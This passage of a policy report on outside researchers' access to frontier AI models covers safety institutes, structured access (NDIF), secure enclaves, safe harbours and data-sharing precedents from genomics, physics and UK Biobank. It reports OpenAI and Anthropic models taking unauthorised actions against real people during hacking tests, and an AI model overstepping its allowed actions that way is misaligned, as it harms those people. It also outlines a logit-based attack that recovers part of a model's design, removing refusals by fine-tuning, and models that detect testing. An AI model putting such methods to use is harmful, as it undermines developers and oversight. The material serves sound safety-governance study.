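Companies that run joint experiments already have some protection from competition claims. A 1993 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research contract, and partners who notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law covers testing and the exchange of research data, but excludes agreements to restrict output. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any new exemption, so competition law looks like a weak reason to refuse further tests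 of this kind.

Felstead supports a broader exemption, modelled on a 2015 law that let companies exchange information about cyberattacks. A draft from the Law Reform Institute would protect exchanges meant to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. Companies could use safety meetings to discuss prices or release dates, so the draft would let the authorities ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

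### What safety institutes can tell each other

Government institutes see information that companies would never show a competitor. The British and American institutes have the best access because the leading companies work with them, and they have to decide how much to share with the rest of the international network. Thurnherr, who also worked on the paper with Bucknall, proposes checking whether any information that would be useful to share may be a company's property, and whether a leak could advance capabilities or endanger security.

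| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluations and managing risk | Early safety research | Results of tests on models not yet released |
| Testing software | Detailed evaluation methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results, once the model is on sale | Weights, private datasets and training secrets |
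| Lessons about running an institute | Forecasts of risks and abilities | Detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers |

She accepts that an institute might still share the items in the last column privately with a trusted ally. She is cautious mainly because the institutes depend on companies' goodwill, and a company whose secrets leaked would stop cooperating. An institute with a legal right to demand information could risk sharing more.

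This arrangement is sensible for weights but works badly for test results, because Kenya or South Korea would learn of a serious fault only after the model was on sale, perhaps to their own citizens. An institute could avoid this without exposing much by sending the others a short warning that an upcoming model had failed a certain kind of test, leaving out how it had made the model fail.

Thurnherr also warns against sharing so efficiently that every institute uses the same methods. In the 2024 pilot, for example, the teams noticed the errors in their maths scores only because they had worked separately.

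### The calls for disclosure in late 2026

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and check compliance. Germany, Canada and Australia signed the call, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

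Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before it introduces a dedicated AI law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover disclosure of risks and incidents as well as independent checks. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a better place to seek agreement than a group of like-minded countries, but its members decide by consensus and either country could weaken the text.

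Sharing incident reports seems the most achievable part of these plans. Countries can agree on what counts as an incident without revealing secrets, and both Thurnherr and Bucknall's group consider such definitions among the easier things to work on together. Giving outside experts enough access will be harder, because "enough" could mean a week of questioning a finished model or a month with its weights and reasoning records.

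A rule requiring companies to disclose information would remove two of the reasons for secrecy. Companies would not lose an advantage to competitors, who would have to disclose the same things, and they would not need agreements with competitors that might break competition law. The rule would not prevent theft or misuse, so it would have to exempt model weights and the most dangerous findings.

Britain is giving up some influence by waiting for an international agreement, since it could set conditions now for any company that wants to sell there. The EU has already done this through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Those reports go to the regulator, so outside researchers will learn from them only if the regulator publishes some of what it receives.

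## Ways for outside researchers to study closed models

A company can keep its model's weights private and still let outside researchers do more than query the model. How much access they need depends on the experiment.

### From questions to training records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, and white-box access is full access to the model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company built and deployed the model, is a separate category because a company can share its records without sharing the model. The table divides these levels more finely.

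| Access | What researchers can do | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Score answers, look for jailbreaks, watch the model carry out tasks | Distillation, embarrassing findings |
| Output probabilities | Measure rare answers without thousands of attempts | Outsiders can work out part of the design |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Test whether narrow training causes wider misbehaviour, bring out hidden abilities | Users can train away refusals |
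| Reading and changing internal activity remotely | Look for signs of lying, switch parts of the network off | Recorded activity reveals more of the design |
| Full weights | Run any experiment on the finished model | Theft, with no way to recall a copy |
| Training data and internal records | Trace a fault to its cause, check the company's claims | Copyright claims, loss of trade secrets |

Even within the first row, access varies widely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several extras that a company can give testers who only ask questions. The company can show them the model's full reasoning, turn off its filters, or provide a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Without these extras, a tester who asks for a poison recipe and gets none can't tell whether the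 model lacks the knowledge or is declining to share it.

Output probabilities help with rare behaviour. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. Suppose it gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer once. A tester with the probabilities can calculate the rate in a single pass:

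P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

This works only for an exact wording, and a harmful plan can be worded in countless ways, so it is most useful for short answers, such as the choice between two actions in Tice and colleagues' scenarios. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) add in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that outsiders can't calculate average precision, a common measure of how well a safety filter works, if the service returns no probabilities.

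Probabilities also give away part of a model's design. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a fixed grid of weights, W, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

A model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model computes their scores from only d numbers, so the lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways. An outsider who collects enough lists can count those ways and learn d, the width of the network. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used this to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The other layers stayed secret, so OpenAI lost little, but the attack helps explain why companies hesitate to reveal more.

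Betley's team found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o using only a fine-tuning service. But such services usually screen the training examples and may reject data that a safety researcher wants to use. Charnock and colleagues therefore count unfiltered fine-tuning as a separate kind of access.

Access to a model's internal activity could help researchers evaluate models that detect when they are being tested. Researchers could look for a pattern that appears when a model treats a situation as artificial, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. They have already found patterns in open-weight models that seem to accompany honesty and lying.

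Companies can share some internal records with almost no effort. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, once got OpenAI to confirm that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's unpublished results. However, a statement like this is hard for anyone else to check. Records matter most after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a business using someone else's model typically has the logs but not the weights, while an outside regulator starts with only the model's visible behaviour.

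### Sending the experiment to the model

Researchers can study a model's internals without receiving a copy if the company runs their code for them, which is the main idea of structured access. The researcher writes the experiment and sends it to a closed environment that has access to the model. The code runs only if the company approves it or it passes an automatic check, and the researcher receives only approved results.

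A limit on the size of results makes theft harder. If each result were limited to 10 megabytes, a thief would need at least 130,000 requests to copy the 1.3 terabytes of weights in a 671-billion-parameter model. A size limit alone isn't enough, because Carlini and colleagues' attack needed comparatively little data. The company would also have to look for series of requests whose combined results would reveal something it wants to protect.

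### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The best working example of structured access, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), serves only open-weight models. Northeastern University in Boston built it with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. By the estimate given earlier, that would roughly cover training one 70-billion-parameter model.

NDIF addresses a shortage of machines and engineering skill. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test where guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models existed, but many researchers couldn't run them.

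A researcher sends NDIF the name of a model, some text, and a list of what to read or change as the model processes the text. In one example, the text is "The truth is the". The researcher's code sets three units in one layer to a high value and requests the model's output, which then ends in "lie" instead of "truth". Software called NNsight turns the code into a graph, which records the operations and how they depend on each other, and sends it to NDIF as a small text file. A large model is spread over many chips, so NDIF gives each chip the whole graph, runs it alongside the model's calculations, and collects the values the researcher asked to save.

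Many users can share one loaded copy of a model because each user's changes apply only to that user's requests. On an ordinary supercomputer, each team has to load its own copy, which takes longer for larger models. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, sending an experiment to NDIF was faster than running it locally for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

NDIF is free for researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to its page *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows the largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, and says users can load other models, including checkpoints, on demand. That Llama dates from 2024, so NDIF makes large models easier to study, but not necessarily recent ones. A European counterpart, described in *eDIF*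 (2025), runs the same software on workstation chips, which have less memory, and handles requests in the order they arrive.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt NDIF's system for closed models and keep the weights secret. Anthropic described a similar system for its own researchers, Garçon, in 2021. Garçon lets them inspect models on a remote cluster, but it runs any code they send, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, and a company couldn't safely open it to outsiders. NDIF is safer because it allows only a restricted list of operations, though a company would still have to add limits on what users can save. Those limits matter much less for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

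### Secure enclaves

Structured access protects the company, but testers also need to keep their questions secret. A developer that sees the questions could train its model to behave safely on them or to hide an ability they measure, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns. A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is a chip, or part of one, that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

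The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the enclave starts, the chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The company and the tester each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. If both confirm the match, the company sends its encrypted weights and the tester sends its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, sends out the agreed results and shuts down.

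OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried this for AI testing in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five public biology questions stood in for the institute's secret test. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes on a joint call, of which only 71 seconds was computing time. OpenMined later acknowledged that neither side had put anything confidential at risk.

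*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Google DeepMind pilot in which two organizations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, an auditing institute, used unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded its results.

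The pilot needed little computing power, since the model ran on one H100. Encryption should slow the model by less than 5%, according to Nvidia's figures rather than measurements from the pilot. The greater demand was on people's time, especially for legal agreements and code review.

The guarantee was also weaker than the name "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that checked the fingerprint, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code, because some of it was Google's private software, and rewriting that from openly published parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Using an independent cloud provider and checking service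 would remove much of the need to trust Google.

An enclave also does not prove that the hidden weights are the ones the company sells, and comparing some answers with those of the public service might miss a small difference. Size is another obstacle because the largest models need many connected chips, and Trask's group warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model.

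These problems look solvable with more engineering. NIST has begun working with OpenMined on similar evaluations, and Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be especially useful for sensitive tests, such as those on hacking. So far, enclaves have protected the test questions but haven't let testers see more of the model. Running NDIF's kind of experiment inside an enclave, as OpenMined suggested in 2024, would be more valuable for safety research.

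### Who gets access in 2026

Most outside researchers can still study closed models only by asking them questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, training data and internal test results as very limited, and says outside access in general depends on the developer's goodwill. It names the American and British government institutes and two non-profit testers, METR and Apollo Research, as exceptions.

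When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the UK AI Security Institute was the only non-American body allowed to assess the model, according to CEPA, a think tank. Within a week, the institute published a warning about the model's hacking ability. But the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls this kind of work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, so either company could stop it.

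Deeper access can also endanger people outside the test. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The institute published an update on its tighter security on 1 October 2026 and said that work remained. An enclave with no outside connection would help contain such a model, but would rule out any test that needs the internet.

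Outside testers are short of time as well as access. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. That is long enough to run existing tests, but rarely to design a new one or find out why an old one failed. With longer testing, the company may have to delay the release, or may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

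The Code also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with basic information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with much greater abilities, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Regulators haven't adopted this scale, and a company could reasonably argue that the Code requires less. Under the AI Act itself, the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it.

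University researchers mostly have to rely on company programmes that give away credit for ordinary use of their models. In 2025, OpenAI offered up to $1,000 per project and reviewed applications every three months, while Anthropic gave credit for work on safety and alignment. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens. That covers several studies of 10,000 short questions each, but only 2% of the 5-billion-token agent experiment priced earlier.

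### Bans, publication and safe harbours

A researcher who pays for access can still lose it. In late 2023 and early 2024, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned his account. Safety researchers who test a model's refusals send the same prompts as people trying to get weapons instructions out of it, and companies have good reason to ban those people.

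*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. Under a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or another independent body could vet applicants, to stop criminals from passing themselves off as researchers. This would also stop a company from choosing only friendly researchers, which is a risk with the credit programmes.

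Copyright law proved a poor way to get the same protection. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, largely because companies' control of their own platforms, rather than the ban, caused the researchers' problems.

Companies that sign the EU's Code agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models once these are on sale, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish what they find. In return, evaluators must not misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. However, the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and it can refuse access to a model it shows to be as safe as one already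 assessed. These protections also don't cover every customer who runs an experiment. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but researchers can download the models whose weights it has released.

### Are open-weight models enough?

Researchers can avoid these negotiations by studying an open-weight model, and the best ones are now close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

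Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months since January 2026 across many abilities, and in October put the lag in cybersecurity at 6–7 months. *How far behind are open models?* reports 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because some open-weight models were trained on the public questions. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says the gap has always been between 6 and 18 months. All of these figures exclude unreleased models that companies use internally.

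For much of safety science, it hardly matters if open-weight models lag behind closed ones by even ten months. Researchers who have the weights don't need anyone's permission to study a model, and they can't lose access through a ban. Open-weight models are also capable enough to show serious dangers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how one of them, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It is hard to argue that researchers need a closed model to study AI hacking.

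Even when researchers are allowed to download a model, they may not be able to run it. Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of 70 H100s, which cost $2,500–5,000 a day to rent at the prices used earlier. Compressing the weights would reduce the number of GPUs needed, but most university groups would still need a shared service like NDIF. Open weights also usually come without the training data, unlike the fully open models that some consortia have made.

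An open-weight model can also differ from closed ones in the ability a researcher wants to study. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing working attacks before releasing the weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback. Such training could make an assistant more manipulative, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Researchers would not discover that effect by studying Kimi.

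The case for special access is therefore strongest when researchers are studying one product, for example to judge whether its maker should release the next version. During a three-month lag, a new danger could also reach the public through a closed model before independent researchers have a comparable model to study.

Developing experiments on open models first can reduce the work of giving researchers special access to closed ones. A team could develop its experiment on an open-weight model through NDIF, fix the mistakes there, and publish the code. The company would then review and run a finished experiment on its closed model instead of supervising months of trial and error. The company would need to support NNsight or something like it, and the team would have to adapt the code to a different network. Even so, researchers could do much more with a week of access if they arrived with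 a method that already worked on an open model.

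## How other sciences decide when data are released

Access to a model lets one team run an experiment, but other teams can check or extend the work only if the first team releases its data. Scientists often have good reasons to withhold data, because whoever holds new data alone has the best chance of making the next discovery, winning the next grant or getting a patent. Many biologists and physicists now release their data anyway, largely because their funders or publishers require it.

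### The Bermuda principles

Between 1990 and 2003, laboratories in six countries took part in the Human Genome Project, which worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Its American planners expected to spend about $3 billion over 15 years. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) explain in *The Bermuda Triangle* that finding a single disease gene could take ten years at the time, and that human geneticists often kept data from competitors even after publishing.

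In 1992 the Human Genome Project's American funders told laboratories to release their data within six months. In February 1996, at a meeting of about 50 scientists and officials in Bermuda, John Sulston and Robert Waterston proposed that laboratories put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters online, preferably each day, and send finished sequence to public databases immediately. They had been sequencing the DNA of a small worm and sharing the results daily, which helped them catch mistakes and avoid doing the same stretch twice. The *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* (1998), by the American genome institute, set the limit at 24 hours.

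Several leading geneticists objected to daily release. Maynard Olson said he needed more than a day just to find out whether a machine was working properly. Craig Venter thought large centres might manage daily release but that it was wrong for most laboratories. The project addressed the concern about quality by separating data into two grades. Laboratories posted unfinished sequence with a warning that it might contain errors, while finished sequence had to be 99.99% accurate. In 1997 the centres also agreed to exchange raw data and reassemble it. They planned to give each set to two centres, which would compete to find errors.

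Daily release also made patents harder to get, because nobody could easily claim to have invented a sequence that was public. The drug company Merck had already announced in 1994 that it would pay Waterston's laboratory to publish fragments of human genes within 48 hours, because it feared that other companies' patents would obstruct its own research. An AI company might fund open safety tools for the same reason, if it expected to depend on a competitor's tools otherwise.

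The principles had no legal force. They worked because two funders, the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing and in 1996 made rapid release a condition of their grants. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own rules on publicly funded data to stay in the project, and China could join in 1999 only because its funders accepted daily release. Holding back data also limited how much DNA a centre could reserve to sequence. From 1997, it could reserve only about three times as much as it had released the year before.

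Even so, compliance was uneven, and some centres with technical problems released data only once a quarter in 1997. American law prevented the NIH from banning patents on work it funded, so the NIH warned laboratories that it would watch for them. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the laboratories seem to have complied voluntarily.

In 1998, Venter became head of Celera, a new company that planned to sequence the genome in three years. Celera and the public project published competing drafts in February 2001, according to The Clinical Times. Celera had combined the public project's data with its own data, which it restricted access to. The public laboratories had therefore helped a competitor, but they had also ensured that anyone could use the genome for free. A safety consortium would have more reason to worry about helping a competitor, because its data might help a company train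 a more dangerous model.

The Human Genome Project Information Archive gives fairness as another reason for the rule, which was meant to stop large centres from gaining a privileged position. A shared AI laboratory could cause resentment if its staff studied results for months before the universities that helped pay for them could see them. But the people who produce data also need some reward. The genome project revised its rules several times between 1998 and 2003 so that others could use new sequence while leaving the first big analysis to the laboratories that had produced it.

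### Journals and the Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Biologists have to deposit a new structure there before they can publish a paper about it. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* says that journals and funders enforce this rule, but that scientists had to press for it first.

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, but release at publication took many years to become the rule. The archive used to let depositors keep some data private for up to four years after publication. Journals were just as slow to require authors to deposit DNA sequences. By 1992, at least 36 had done so, but the editor of *Nature* refused, and some sequences published there took a year or more to reach a public database. A single prestigious journal can weaken a rule like this by not adopting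 it, because authors can publish there instead.

*Protein Data Bank* reports that the archive held nearly 200,000 structures by 2022, and *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* counts at least 60,000 contributors. According to an estimate in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, repeating all the experiments would cost about $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure. The archive costs about $5 million a year to run, though that figure probably covers only its American branch. *Structural biology data archiving* puts the cost of keeping a structure permanently at about 1% of the cost of determining it. The archive may be worth less than $19 billion, since nobody would repeat every experiment, but even a small fraction of that value would make it a bargain.

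In 2020, researchers at DeepMind used these structures to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* states that this would have been impossible without the archive. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* describes a database of more than 214 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as biologists have determined by experiment. The first depositors could not have planned for this, but DeepMind could use their work decades later because it was in a common file format, first developed in 1976, and specialists had checked the entries.

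An archive for AI safety research might also turn out to be most useful for something nobody has thought of yet, so researchers should save more detail than their current studies need. The drawback is that depositors can't control how others use open data. Almost everyone welcomed AlphaFold, but a company could use an archive of transcripts to train a competing model.

### Embargoes in physics

Physicists often spend decades building a detector, and few would do so if outsiders could publish the first discovery from it. They therefore embargo the data, which gives the people who produced it time to use it first.

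CERN's treaty has required the laboratory to publish its results since the 1950s, but a common policy on releasing the data behind them came much later. In its open data policy, CERN (2020) divides data from the Large Hadron Collider into four levels.

| Level | What it contains | When outsiders get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Papers and the detailed numbers behind them | At publication |
| 2 | Simplified samples for teaching | When each experiment chooses |
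| 3 | Particle collisions reconstructed from detector signals | From about five years after a run ends |
| 4 | Raw detector signals | Small samples, if the experiment agrees |

Each level 3 release should be in proportion to the amount of similar data the experiment has collected, but the policy sets no fixed percentage. The full set should follow when the collaboration closes. Experiments have a lot of discretion because they may hold back data that their members are still analysing. All four main experiments endorsed the policy.

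CERN withholds the raw signals, but its own physicists don't generally have direct access to them either, because the files are enormous and interpreting them requires detailed knowledge of the detector. A central team converts the signals into level 3 data, which CERN publishes with simulated collisions, analysis software, worked examples and virtual computers that can run the software. It still warns outsiders that they will lack much of the unwritten knowledge its teams have built up over decades.

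Records of AI tests need similar supporting material. Without the tools and original files, outsiders would struggle to find a mistake like the wrong file name in the safety institutes' hacking exercise.

Gravitational-wave astronomers use shorter embargoes. They measure tiny ripples in space with the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors in the United States, Italy and Japan. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2025) says the three teams analyse their data together, then publish the data from each observing run on a shared website. Virgo's *Data Open Access* says the site also offers software and that dozens of outside teams have used the data. LIGO's data management plan also follows a funder's rules, in this case those of the US National Science Foundation.

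The waits have become shorter. Going by the release dates in LIGO's *Public Data Releases for O4 and O5* (2024, revised 2025), outsiders waited 19 months after the end of the first part of the latest run and 16 months after the second. They are due to get the third part on 16 December 2026, 13 months after it ended. The teams published a list of 128 new candidate signals with the first release, according to EGO's *GWTC-4.0* (2025), so their members had a chance to find the most interesting events before outsiders got the data.

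AI researchers could adopt the same principle with a shorter embargo. Under a five-year embargo, data released in December 2026 would date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even 13 months is longer than many models stay on the market. A better starting point would be 30 business days, which is how long companies can normally delay evaluators' findings under the EU's Code of Practice. Findings that defenders need time to act on could be delayed longer.

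### Human data and the UK Biobank breach

Downloading a protein structure or a gravitational-wave signal harms nobody. Medical records and DNA are more sensitive because someone might work out whose they are, so biobanks usually vet researchers before giving them access. An AI archive with dangerous transcripts or unreleased weights would probably need to vet researchers too.

UK Biobank holds health data, biological samples and DNA sequences from 500,000 volunteers. Researchers from any country can apply to use the data, whether they work for a university or a company. UK Biobank (2026) describes its safeguards in a report on a serious breach that April. They follow a set of principles called the Five Safes:

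- **Data:** researchers don't receive names, addresses or other direct identifiers.
- **Projects:** each project must be health research in the public interest, and a committee reviews applications.
- **People:** staff check the researchers' credentials.
- **Settings:** institutions sign a contract to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ends.
- **Outputs:** staff review the papers that researchers publish.

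From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers. Whole genome sequences were too large to download this way, so in 2021 UK Biobank opened an online platform for analysing them. In 2024 it made the platform the default for all data and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their own results, however, and nobody checked whether these files contained participants' records.

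In April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found three listings and traced them to projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers said that an unregistered person had exported the data through a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank couldn't independently verify these explanations. It believes nobody bought the data. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reported that the data on offer included genome sequences. That seems unlikely, since UK Biobank says researchers could never download whole genomes, and its report describes tables of health and other data.

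UK Biobank had lost track of some older copies too. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted data after their contracts ended. Some researchers had accidentally exposed participants' data on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Journals often require authors to publish their code, to make science more open, and these researchers had uploaded the data along with it.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and told more than 28,000 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval to let them back in stages. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening.

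So far, the closure appears to have harmed researchers more than the breach harmed participants. Researchers lost months of work and feared missing thesis and funding deadlines. By 22 May, only 158 of the about 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. An archive that researchers depend on needs working safeguards from the start, because adding them later may require closing the archive.

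UK Biobank estimates that checking everything that leaves the platform by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it hopes to have an automatic system in early 2027. Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight must continue after a committee has approved a project. The breach supports this view, since vetting a researcher does little good if someone else can use the account. But a small AI archive could not afford to check thousands of users continuously, so it would do better to admit a few projects at a time.

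AI models make these checks harder. UK Biobank warns that a model trained on participants' records could reproduce them, so a researcher who exports the model's weights might also export the data. An archive of dangerous AI transcripts would have the same problem if users could train models on the transcripts and export those models.

### What AI safety research has and lacks

The cases suggest four conditions for successful sharing. AI safety research doesn't fully meet any of them, though progress on some would be fairly easy.

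| Condition | How other sciences meet it | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| A standard unit of data | A stretch of DNA, a protein structure, an observing run | Partly: weights have common file formats, but test records vary |
| Someone who can compel release | Funders and journals | Mostly missing, especially for companies |
| Credit for depositors | Citations and time to publish first | Partly: academics gain citations, companies gain less |
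| Steady upkeep | Long-term public funding and permanent staff | Mostly missing: many projects depend on short grants or donated machines |

A standard unit is probably the easiest to arrange. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have promised a standard format for their findings. They could start with one kind of record and add others later. The first might be a transcript with the details that the safety institutes, in their guidance, already tell testers to record. Without those details, a common format would help researchers collect records but not interpret them.

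Giving academics credit for their data takes little more than a short embargo and a permanent identifier for each dataset, which CERN requires outside users to cite. Companies would need a different reason to deposit data, because they benefit little from citations.

Storage need not be expensive either. One of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models cost roughly $30,000–60,000 in chip time to train, and its weights take up about 14 gigabytes. If 1% of the training cost were set aside for archiving, as for protein structures, each model would have $300–600. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte per month, that would store one copy for about a century. Staff to check deposits and help users would cost far more, and short grants can't guarantee their salaries every year.

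The hardest condition to meet is that someone must be able to compel release. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could set the rules because they paid for nearly all the human genome sequencing, whereas frontier AI companies pay for their own research. Conferences could refuse papers without data, as journals do for protein structures, but companies can publish on their own websites instead.

Public computing centres have more influence over universities than over companies with their own data centres. In the early 1990s, a British genome centre gave researchers free materials and access to its database if they shared their results, and those who didn't had to wait longer for service. A centre such as the one that runs Isambard-AI could do the same by giving new GPU-hours first to teams that had deposited the data from their last project. This would not work on companies with their own data centres,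 which would probably withhold data they wanted to keep private unless a law required them to release it.

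## Open repositories for AI safety research

AI safety has no central archive like the Protein Data Bank where a computing centre could require researchers to deposit their data. Universities, companies, non-profits and government bodies keep separate collections, many of them on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for free. Some are large and well made, but there is no common catalogue or format.

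### Text for training models

A team that wants to repeat an experiment like the one by Tice and colleagues needs the same training text, so people must be allowed to copy it. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including patents, court rulings, old books, computer code and British parliamentary debates. They trained two models on it with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power but on unlicensed text.

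The longer run needs about 58,000 GPU-hours by the formula used earlier, or $90,000–175,000 of chip time. At roughly four bytes per token, the whole corpus is about 2 trillion tokens. That is plenty for small models, but training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about eight passes through it.

Common Corpus is about as large but covers more languages, so it has much less English. Smaller collections fill gaps in particular languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) gathered 155 billion tokens of German from 41 sources, and *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) added 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained.

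Researchers have started to build on each other's collections. The Dutch corpus, for example, includes material from Common Corpus. *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluates influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a model's output. The team took text from Common Corpus and Wikipedia, removed Common Corpus documents that looked like bad scans, labelled the sentences' grammar and released a corpus of about 10 billion words. If influence functions work well enough, safety researchers could use them to trace a harmful answer to the training documents that contributed to it.

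### Conversations and agent transcripts

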